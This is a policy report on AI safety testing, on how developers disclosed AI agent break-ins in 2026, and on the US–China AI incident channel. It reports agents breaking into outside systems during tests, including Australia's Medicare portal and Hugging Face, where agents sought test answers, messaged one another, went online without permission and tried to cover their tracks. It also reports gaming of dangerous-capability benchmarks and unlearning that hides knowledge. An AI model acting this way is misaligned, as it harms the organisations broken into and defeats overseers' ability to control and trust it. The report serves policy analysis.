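The other reason for keeping questions private is contamination, since a published benchmark can accidentally end up in the web text that developers use for training. Some testers deal with this by replacing the questions. LiveCodeBench, a programming test that Shanghai AI Lab used, adds new problems from coding competitions every month. The VCT's questions would be much harder to replace because there are no monthly competitions in troubleshooting virus experiments to supply new ones.

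Developers can also have a reason to aim for a low score on tests of dangerous abilities. A company that wants to look responsible could train its model to fail WMDP, or to refuse the exact requests in SOSBench, without making it much safer. A developer may also sincerely believe that a low WMDP score means the knowledge is gone, since researchers use the benchmark to develop unlearning techniques. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that unlearning tends to hide knowledge rather than remove it, and that retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples can bring it back. Testers could use unpublished questions to detect a model that had only learned to avoid the public ones, but not one whose knowledge was still there but hidden. To detect hidden knowledge, they have to attack the model, and the most thorough attacks require its weights.

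### Same questions, different scores

The settings used to run a public test can change a score considerably. In the Shanghai report, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 95.6 per cent of SOSBench's biology requests when it reasoned before answering and 67.9 per cent when it did not. Without reasoning, its ProtocolQA score also fell, from 73.2 to 63.0 per cent. The Lab limited the length of answers from models without a reasoning mode, and ran four parts of LAB-Bench without the search tools that models were meant to use. It disclosed these choices, so a careful reader can allow for them, but a government that wanted to dismiss the scores could cite them as reasons.

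Publication makes mistakes easier to catch. In one passage, the Lab cites success rates on CyBench of 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and only 7.5 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 as evidence that reasoning models such as R1 are better at hacking. It presumably swapped the two figures. An American tester could check by running both models, since the puzzles and the weights are public.

Chinese testers can't check American results as thoroughly. Shanghai AI Lab had to test closed American models through their developers' online services, with the developers' safeguards in place, so a refusal may conceal an ability the model has. CAISI has had access to American models without those outer safeguards. For an unreleased model, a rival must rely on the developer's account of which version it tested and how much effort it put into the test.

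The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), a report led jointly from Beijing and Cambridge, has contributors from Alibaba, Huawei and MiniMax as well as the British Standards Institution and the French group SaferAI. It calls for evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence", and also for ways to check whether developers keep their safety commitments. Sharing more test questions would help produce such evidence but would do little to verify commitments, because a developer can answer a public test honestly with one model and release another.

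## Break-ins by AI agents in 2026: who was told, and when

A developer can warn others only about what it knows its models have done. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during training or testing. The known victims include private companies and a government agency in Australia, a close ally of the United States. Neither the developers nor the US government had a military reason to withhold warnings from these victims, so the speed of those warnings roughly indicates the fastest warning a rival could expect.

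### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026 in Australia (still 18 June in California), an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was working on a question about medical spending and had already failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

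The portal held overall figures on health spending and drug subsidies, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive". Much of the anger in Australia was about how late the government found out.

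OpenAI had recorded the break-in internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. It told Australia on 10 September, at least 29 days later and 83 days after the break-in. It emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. The email described the flaw and what the agent had read, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But it was about a "security vulnerability", which may have made it look like a routine tip.

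Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. They began checking the flaw after the weekend and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. That evening they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. They rated the impact as "low". The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard about the break-in on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived.

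The government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public two days later, Australian time, after complaining to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all." The complaint was fair, but Australian officials took another nine days after the notification to tell him.

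They were also in no hurry to tell the public. On 18 September a member of the responsible minister's staff noticed that OpenAI had just disclosed six other incidents, and wondered whether it would announce this one too. The security chief at Services Australia said he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent. He may have wanted time to secure the system, but the government also had reason to be embarrassed, because it had failed to notice the break-in.

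On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports another explanation, that staff had seen the matter as technical and so wrote to their technical counterparts.

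Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now gives notice even when it does not fully understand what happened. The week before, it had taken no more than 48 hours to warn the state of New South Wales about another break-in. An alarm now goes off during tests if a model uses the internet in a way it should not, so OpenAI no longer has to find such events in old records.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test looked for the answers by breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face discovered the break-in without help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had run the attack and had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not know which model was responsible,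 and thought it could be either a hosted model with broken safeguards or a freely downloadable one.

For the five days before OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, the public knew that an AI agent had attacked a major platform but not whose agent it was. At first, OpenAI did not know either. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that a security alert on 19 July started the company's investigation, and that it connected its agents to the attack the next day. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and made its public announcement within about a day of making that connection.

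OpenAI could have found out earlier, because some of the most useful information was already inside the company but did not reach the people who needed it. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's own report that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

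OpenAI was much quicker to report a software flaw. By 8 July, three days after opening its security investigation, it had told JFrog about a flaw in a JFrog program that OpenAI's agents had misused. Software companies have long had a routine for reporting flaws, but they had no comparable routine for telling an organisation that one of their models had broken into it.

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked the two organisations to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), which excluded the warning signs in May and the Medicare break-in in June. OpenAI had by then known about the Medicare break-in for at least two weeks and had still not told Australia.

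Hugging Face also had help from a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, in analysing the attack. It first tried leading models that companies offer online, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which required nothing from any Chinese organisation and kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data from leaving its systems.

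### Cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company began its review on 23 July and by the next day had found that Claude models had broken into three organisations. It wrote to all three on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. In the worst case, the model obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a malicious program that the model put online ran on 15 real computers.

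While collecting records for METR to examine, Anthropic discovered that its first search had missed many of them. These included records of a fourth break-in, from January, which the company disclosed on 9 September. *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026), from the Japanese site Mynavi News, reports that Anthropic blamed the omissions on its haste to publish and its reliance on an AI agent to search the records. The company then checked about 481 million records and found no further case as serious.

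Anthropic's first three cases and Google's case all happened in tests with Irregular, an outside security firm. In one of these tests, in May, a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies. According to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), Irregular alerted Google at the end of July, but Google said nothing in public until the *Wall Street Journal* asked about the case in September. Google confirmed it on 18 September.

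Google said it had informed the three companies, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. A spokesperson said it had also notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Both articles list Meta among the companies that had already disclosed a similar incident involving Irregular, but neither gives the date of that break-in or of Meta's warning to the victim.

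According to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, OpenAI agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and the company chose not to disclose this until Reuters reported it in early September.

| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to victim | Notice to a government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | by 9 September | not stated | 9 September |
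| Anthropic, three organisations | from April | 24 July | 27 July, one not yet reached by 30 July | not stated | 30 July |
| Google, three companies | May | late July | date not stated | date not stated | 18 September, after a press inquiry |
| OpenAI, Medicare | 18 June | by 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | 24 September, by the government |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 or 21 July | by 16 July, from the victim | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI |

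In most of these cases, detection took longer than any later step. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in and three months to find the earliest of the others, but only three days to write to the victims in July. In the Medicare case, detection and notification were both slow. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to record the break-in and another month to send the email.

### Why the notices were late

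Developers run so many tests that nobody can read all the records. In October OpenAI was using about 7,000 dedicated processors to search 50 petabytes of data, which cost more than $500,000 a day. By then it had warned over 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Many of these incidents may have been minor, but with so many organisations warned, the publicly known cases are probably a small sample.

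A company that gives notice may also be admitting to a crime. Albanese said that the Australian inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI. There is no public evidence that lawyers delayed the email, and Kwon's explanation that the company wanted more facts is plausible. But a company that fears prosecution also has good reason to want more facts before giving notice, so outsiders cannot easily tell the two motives apart.

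Concern for reputation is easier to see in decisions about publication. Google argued that its case did not warrant disclosure because the case had caused no harm, and compared it to a "bug bounty", in which a company pays outsiders to find its flaws. The comparison is weak because the three companies had not invited anyone to test their systems. Google's better argument is that its model stopped each time it identified the target as real. Other developers could have learned from that behaviour too if Google had published it in July.

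OpenAI also had no agreed standard to follow. Kwon said it was trying to write one for its own voluntary use and should have consulted more people. In mid-September the company introduced a framework for disclosing such incidents. A news report that circulated in the Australian minister's office said OpenAI would publish cases within six business days once they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. These deadlines would help the public, but victims need to know sooner.

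### What the law requires

Several governments now require reports of AI incidents, though mostly for events worse than these. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. The Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Reading files on a statistics portal probably does not meet that definition. It is also doubtful whether the duty covers a research model that a developer never put on the European market.

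Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has given developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model to get round its developer's controls can also count, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack might qualify under the deception rule, since METR and Redwood found that the agents often tried to cover their tracks. The Medicare break-in probably would not. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline but does not take effect until January 2027.

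China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, place the duty to report mainly on whoever runs the affected network. Most operators must report incidents above a set severity within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour. A Chinese company in Hugging Face's position might therefore have had to tell its government days before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

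The European rule can require an American company to report to a foreign authority, but none of these AI laws requires a developer to warn the organisation its model broke into or notify the Australian or Chinese government. Australia is considering its own mandatory reporting rules. Kwon said OpenAI would support such rules in Australia and other countries, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

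### If the victim were Chinese

A better line of communication between governments would have saved about a month in the Medicare case, and perhaps part of the nine days the warning took to reach the prime minister. It could not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI found the break-in. The US–China incident channel also can't speed up the discovery of a break-in.

A similar five days of uncertainty to those after Hugging Face's disclosure would be more dangerous between rival states. If a Chinese ministry found an intruder working through American computers, its officials might well suspect the NSA. A message from Washington that a test had gone wrong would help only if the Chinese officials believed it, as with the US–Russia cyber hotline. Washington could support its story with records of what the agent did, but they would show Beijing how capable an unreleased model was. Even in friendlier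 conditions, METR had only partial access to OpenAI's data, and Anthropic initially withheld most of its transcripts to protect the victims.

A full notice would also reveal the flaw the agent had used. Australia needed that information to fix it. If a developer asked American officials for advice before writing to Beijing, they might tell it to wait so that intelligence agencies could use the flaw first.

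A short notice would avoid much of this if it gave only the system an agent had entered and the date, and left out the model's name and the method. The receiver could check its own records, which makes such a notice more useful than a vague terrorism tip. Kwon's lesson that partial information is better than none applies here, although a suspicious government might read the missing details as concealment.

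The message also has to reach someone who recognises its importance. Services Australia had a security team that worked around the clock, but OpenAI's email still sat unread in a public inbox for a day and a half. An American company writing to a general address at a Chinese ministry could not expect a faster response, and it might not know which ministry to try. Naming an office on each side to receive such messages is probably the easiest improvement available, and neither government would have to reveal anything about its models.

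## The US–China talks on AI risk, 2024 to 2026

The governments of the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, held their first official talks on the dangers of AI in 2024. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. This is their only direct attempt so far to share such information, and most of the practical details were still missing when they announced it.

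### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start the talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two governments needed an emergency line for AI. A large American delegation went to Geneva in May 2024 with high hopes.

Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. It soon turned the conversation to export controls, the American rules that limit China's access to advanced chips. A history of the talks from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the same meeting more politely, as an in-depth discussion of AI risks and global governance.

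Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the Los Angeles Times two explanations. He said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. He also thought they were less interested than Americans in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and so found the idea of losing control of it rather abstract. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts the second explanation. He says Chinese technologists follow American work closely and that China did not choose to fall behind.

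The incident channel's prospects depend partly on which explanation is right. If Chinese officials really found the danger abstract, the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 may have changed their minds. If they were mainly using the meeting to bargain over chips, they could do so again whenever Washington tightens its controls.

The make-up of the delegations may also have been a problem. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) cite the stalled Geneva meeting as a reason to send senior officials together with genuine technical experts.

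In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not rule out AI in the sensors and communications that inform such a decision. These are part of nuclear command and control, so the Los Angeles Times's description of an agreement to keep AI out of command and control is too broad. The statement also did not require either country to share information or prove that it was complying. Sullivan still valued it as a sign that the two governments could agree on something about AI.

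He says that he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that the team took a "far more laissez-faire" view. The official talks lapsed, but experts from the two countries kept meeting unofficially. More than 30 of them met in Dubai in November 2025, according to a notice from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing (*The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*, 2025). They discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and used specific scenarios to compare what each side means by "loss of control". The two governments would later need the same definitions to decide which incidents to report.

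### The Beijing summit

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in Washington and Beijing about the model had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the idea of an emergency channel. A senior official said before the summit that the channel's form and level of formality had not yet been decided.

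Mythos explains the American change of mind better than the Chinese one, because some Chinese calls for dialogue and cooperation came before Anthropic announced the model. The newsletter aisafetychina reports that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called in January for the official dialogue to resume. In February Fu Ying, the former vice minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. Neither was stating government policy, but just before the summit the official *People's Daily* also described AI safety risks as a shared challenge for China and the United States.

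After the visit, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) from Xinhua, the state news agency. Preventing terrorists and criminal gangs from misusing AI was a fairly easy aim for both to accept. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) says that both worried about such misuse. The Wire China, an American magazine, cites US media reports that the summit agenda covered the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors, autonomous weapons and unexpected behaviour by AI systems. Neither government had officially confirmed that list.

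Keeping powerful models away from criminals is harder to agree on in practice, because Chinese companies publish many of the best downloadable models. Strict rules on releasing weights could therefore hurt China more than the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander suggested in July that the two governments leave open-source policy, export controls and access to American models out of the talks. They wanted a modest exchange of technical practices on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI systems, without any negotiation. This would avoid several likely disputes, but the talks would then do little to stop criminals from downloading a dangerous model.

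Expectations differed in the two countries. A Fudan University assessment of the summit (2026) found that it had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. In Washington, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times shortly before the summit that there was "almost no support" for formal talks with China on AI governance among policymakers, who he said saw a winner-takes-all race. The newspaper also reported a common American suspicion that China claims to be behind in a technology to win concessions. It cited the Obama administration's cybersecurity negotiations as a case in which Washington later felt the result had disadvantaged American companies.

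### Bessent's proposal

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a more specific proposal on 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House. Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who leads the trade talks, at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan and suggested that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a communication channel, well short of a treaty. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks excluded chip export controls.

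The exclusion prevented a repeat of Geneva, at least in these meetings. It also meant China discussed AI safety without the subject it had most consistently wanted to reopen. China did not immediately accept the proposal. Its official account called the exchanges candid and constructive, and mentioned AI but not the alert system.

The Americans had also intended to ask AI laboratories in both countries to share threat information, according to an earlier Nikkei report that Stanciuc cites. This would have gone well beyond incident notification, since a laboratory would have had to report what it knew about attackers even when its own model had not caused an incident. Neither government mentioned the idea in the agreement that followed.

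Bessent and He are economic officials, and the AI talks now take place through the channel used for trade negotiations. This is practical because the two teams already meet often. But a trade dispute could easily interrupt the AI talks too, and tariff negotiators would struggle to judge a report about an escaped AI agent without technical staff.

### Two versions of one agreement

Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit on Friday 25 September. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry published its version, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes both documents and shows that their AI passages are almost identical.

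| Point | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Their status | established | agreed on establishing |
| Their subject | risks and benefits | risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
| Incident channel | agreed to establish, for "SI incidents" | agreed to establish, for "AI incidents" |

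"Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general. The Trump administration plainly means "SI incidents" to include those involving today's models, although researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and it continued to use "artificial intelligence" itself.

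The difference over the date is small too, although "by November" would let American officials count an earlier meeting. What both texts leave out is much more important:

- which events either government has to report;
- which office sends a notice, and which receives it;
- what a notice has to contain;
- how soon after an incident, or its discovery, the notice is due.

When the White House announced the channel, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that details were missing about what would trigger its use and what information it would carry. The 2013 US–Russia cyber agreement was more specific, since it at least named the offices at each end. The American and Chinese militaries also agreed in September to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication, but the Chinese text does not connect it with the AI channel.

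People close to the Chinese negotiators said the vagueness was due to a lack of time. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), quotes them as saying that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, so its articles are a useful guide to what Beijing wants people to hear. The article suggested that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a side fails to report.

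The list shows that Chinese commentators had noticed most of the gaps. Its last item would be difficult for Washington, because penalties for failing to report would turn Bessent's informal channel into something closer to a treaty. Yuyuan Tantian also argued that without notices there would be no record of past cases from which to learn how AI risks develop. On this view, the channel would serve as a shared accident record as well as an alarm, so it would need fuller reports than an alarm alone.

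The governments also described different purposes. Bessent said future talks could cover protocols for uncontrollable AI agents and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons abilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In the same article, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomes the dialogue but wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. China could pursue both bilateral talks and a central UN role, but the two governments would hardly want to share a notice about a flaw or a live attack with the whole UN.

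### What should trigger a notice

American specialists have suggested different thresholds for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. His example is an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

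If the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal had broken into a Chinese portal instead, Triolo's rule would have required a notice to Beijing, but Chan's probably would not have, because the break-in did no known serious harm. A low threshold would give the offices in both countries regular practice and some early warning, but it could also produce many messages, given how many organisations OpenAI alone has had to warn. With a high threshold, the first real message might arrive during a crisis, from an office the other side had never dealt with.

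Triolo also points out that both governments would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Neither China's rules on cybersecurity incidents nor California's AI law fully does this, so American officials might have no reports to send through the channel. Triolo suggests that technical staff in the existing AI safety institutes or in new bodies could handle the notices.

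Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks communication should quickly reach the leaders of both countries if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. A channel suits accidents and criminal attacks better than state operations, since neither government is likely to report its own operations.

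Researchers in both countries worry that one side could mistake an AI accident for a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Christopher LaRoche raised this danger in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A text from Tsinghua CISS raises it too, and also gives the shared danger of biological misuse as a reason to keep channels open while the two countries compete.

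Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most that the relationship allows. In his view, the United States leads, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still thinks that talks could build some confidence and help both governments understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University sees a conversation about risks as the easiest first step. Triolo is a little more hopeful about the channel and thinks it could stay useful in periods of tension, provided the two sides protect the sensitive information that goes through it.

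### Trump's reluctance

Before the September summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. Xi instead spoke about keeping AI under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

The day after the summit, Trump told reporters that he would "rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot". He put the American lead at a year or more and said he was not looking to "open it up", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. By 2 October he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He had just announced a voluntary safety accord with six American technology companies.

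Trump's remarks on 26 September read most naturally as a refusal to share technology, which would still let an official send Beijing a bare notice of a break-in. But the officials who run the channel would have to judge how much detail the president would tolerate, and if unsure they would probably send less. Chan, however, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave the president more freedom to approve discussions, though Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

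In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent went further than the president, saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between them.

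The speech gave slightly more detail about the channel. According to the official text, as quoted in *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026) by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, the channel was still being created, and each country would use it to promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. This gives the duty to report to the country that knows most about the model. But it leaves unclear which country should report some incidents, such as an attack on American hospitals by a Chinese criminal gang using a model downloaded from an American company.

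Sharing testing practices would be more ambitious than sharing notices. The two governments could begin with guides that are already public, such as those of the International Network, without losing anything. Bessent did not say whether he meant more than this. An exchange would conflict more with Trump's wish not to open anything up as it came closer to covering elicitation methods or private test questions.

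### Chip controls three days before a summit

On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued new rules on China's access to advanced chips. They cover overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rules took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Guidance issued on 1 December gave some operators that already provide such services until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

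The effect on Chinese developers could be large. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the company's major releases, now roughly six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all access to overseas computing. Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.2, was already late with its next model, and one source thought the new limits could delay it into 2027 or beyond. Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind the leading American ones in the near term, but he thinks switching to Chinese chips could make the country's AI industry less vulnerable over time.

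The rules create a difficulty for the incident channel. A full report from a Chinese developer about a model that escaped its controls might reveal where the model was running. If that was a rented data centre in a third country, American officials could use the information to cut off the supply. A Chinese company would then have a reason to leave out the location, which investigators might need.

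China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rules, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But as far as the public accounts show, Xi did not make AI talks conditional on lifting the rules. This differs from what the participants described in Geneva. China may have decided to raise chips elsewhere, since Bessent and Greer negotiate with the same Chinese officials about trade.

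### Shenzhen and the unwritten understanding

At the meeting on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state-run newspaper Global Times (2026). The Chinese account also included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. The United States had not yet published its own account when Bloomberg reported on the talks in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, an article carried by The Straits Times.

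The most specific result became public when Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding, so its scope is uncertain. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions or operations. The first version would apply to a ship's defences that fire automatically at an incoming missile, but the second might not.

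At a press conference the same day, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The Czech site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that in Shenzhen he had called minimal safeguards a positive thing, but that when a reporter asked what they would be, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

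The new understanding is much wider than the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but officers applying it have no text to work from. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that he agreed with the idea, but that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. The Pentagon has similar ambitions. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

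In the same interview, Bessent argued that the United States had to stay ahead. He said that any AI-based attack comes from foreign models, which he called "predominantly Chinese". That is wrong, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the spying campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 relied on Claude. The claim also makes the channel harder to run, because a Chinese official who reported an incident could expect an American cabinet member to cite it as further proof that Chinese models are dangerous.

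Chinese scholars disagreed about how much the summit had achieved. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told *Global Times* that the leaders had reached consensus on a range of issues and that working teams should now implement it. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the meeting the friendliest of the year but told Bloomberg that it would not change the American choice to compete. He did not expect such summits to change relations substantively.

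### The exchange due in November

The working-level talks were to follow a week later. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site UDN, says both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade consultations. It counts the September talks between He and Bessent as the first round, which fits the reference to a "next" exchange in both governments' texts. Other reports described the November meeting as the first.

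It is not clear whether the meeting on 27 November took place. A caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri published on 24 November, still described the next dialogue as due that month, so the Chinese magazine did not treat the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. The article proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. By early December, neither government was known to have publicly confirmed the meeting. After the September round, China's commerce ministry had announced within days that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI. A delay in publishing results would not be unusual, but the lack of even a short notice makes it doubtful that the meeting went ahead on time.

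On 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were setting up, and neither has publicly named an office to run it or announced that it is working. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could settle the details.

American officials may already have had an incident to raise. On 4 December, *Chinese-linked hackers said to be behind recent security breaches* (The Times of Israel, 2026) cited a *New York Times* report that hackers tied to China had probably used an advanced AI tool to break into several US government systems, including sensitive CIA and FBI networks. The breaches would fall into Sisson's category of deliberate attacks. If Washington believes the Chinese state was involved, a message through the channel would be an accusation, much like the American messages to Moscow in 2016. If the hackers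 were criminals using a Chinese model, Beijing would be responsible for sending the first notice, based on Bessent's description of the channel.

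## Why rivals withhold: the incentives compared across the cases

An American official who learns that an American model has broken into a Chinese hospital's computers may soon have to decide how much to tell Beijing through the new incident channel. People in the earlier cases faced similar decisions, and they had seven main reasons to share little or nothing:

- loss of lead: the information helps the rival to catch up;
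- loss of a weapon: once the rival repairs a flaw, the sender can no longer exploit it;
- exposure of sources: the rival works out how the sender knew;
- admission of fault: the sender reveals its own failure and may have to pay for it;
- doubt that the rival will act: the sender takes a risk and may get no safety in return;
- free-riding: the receiver uses the information and contributes nothing;
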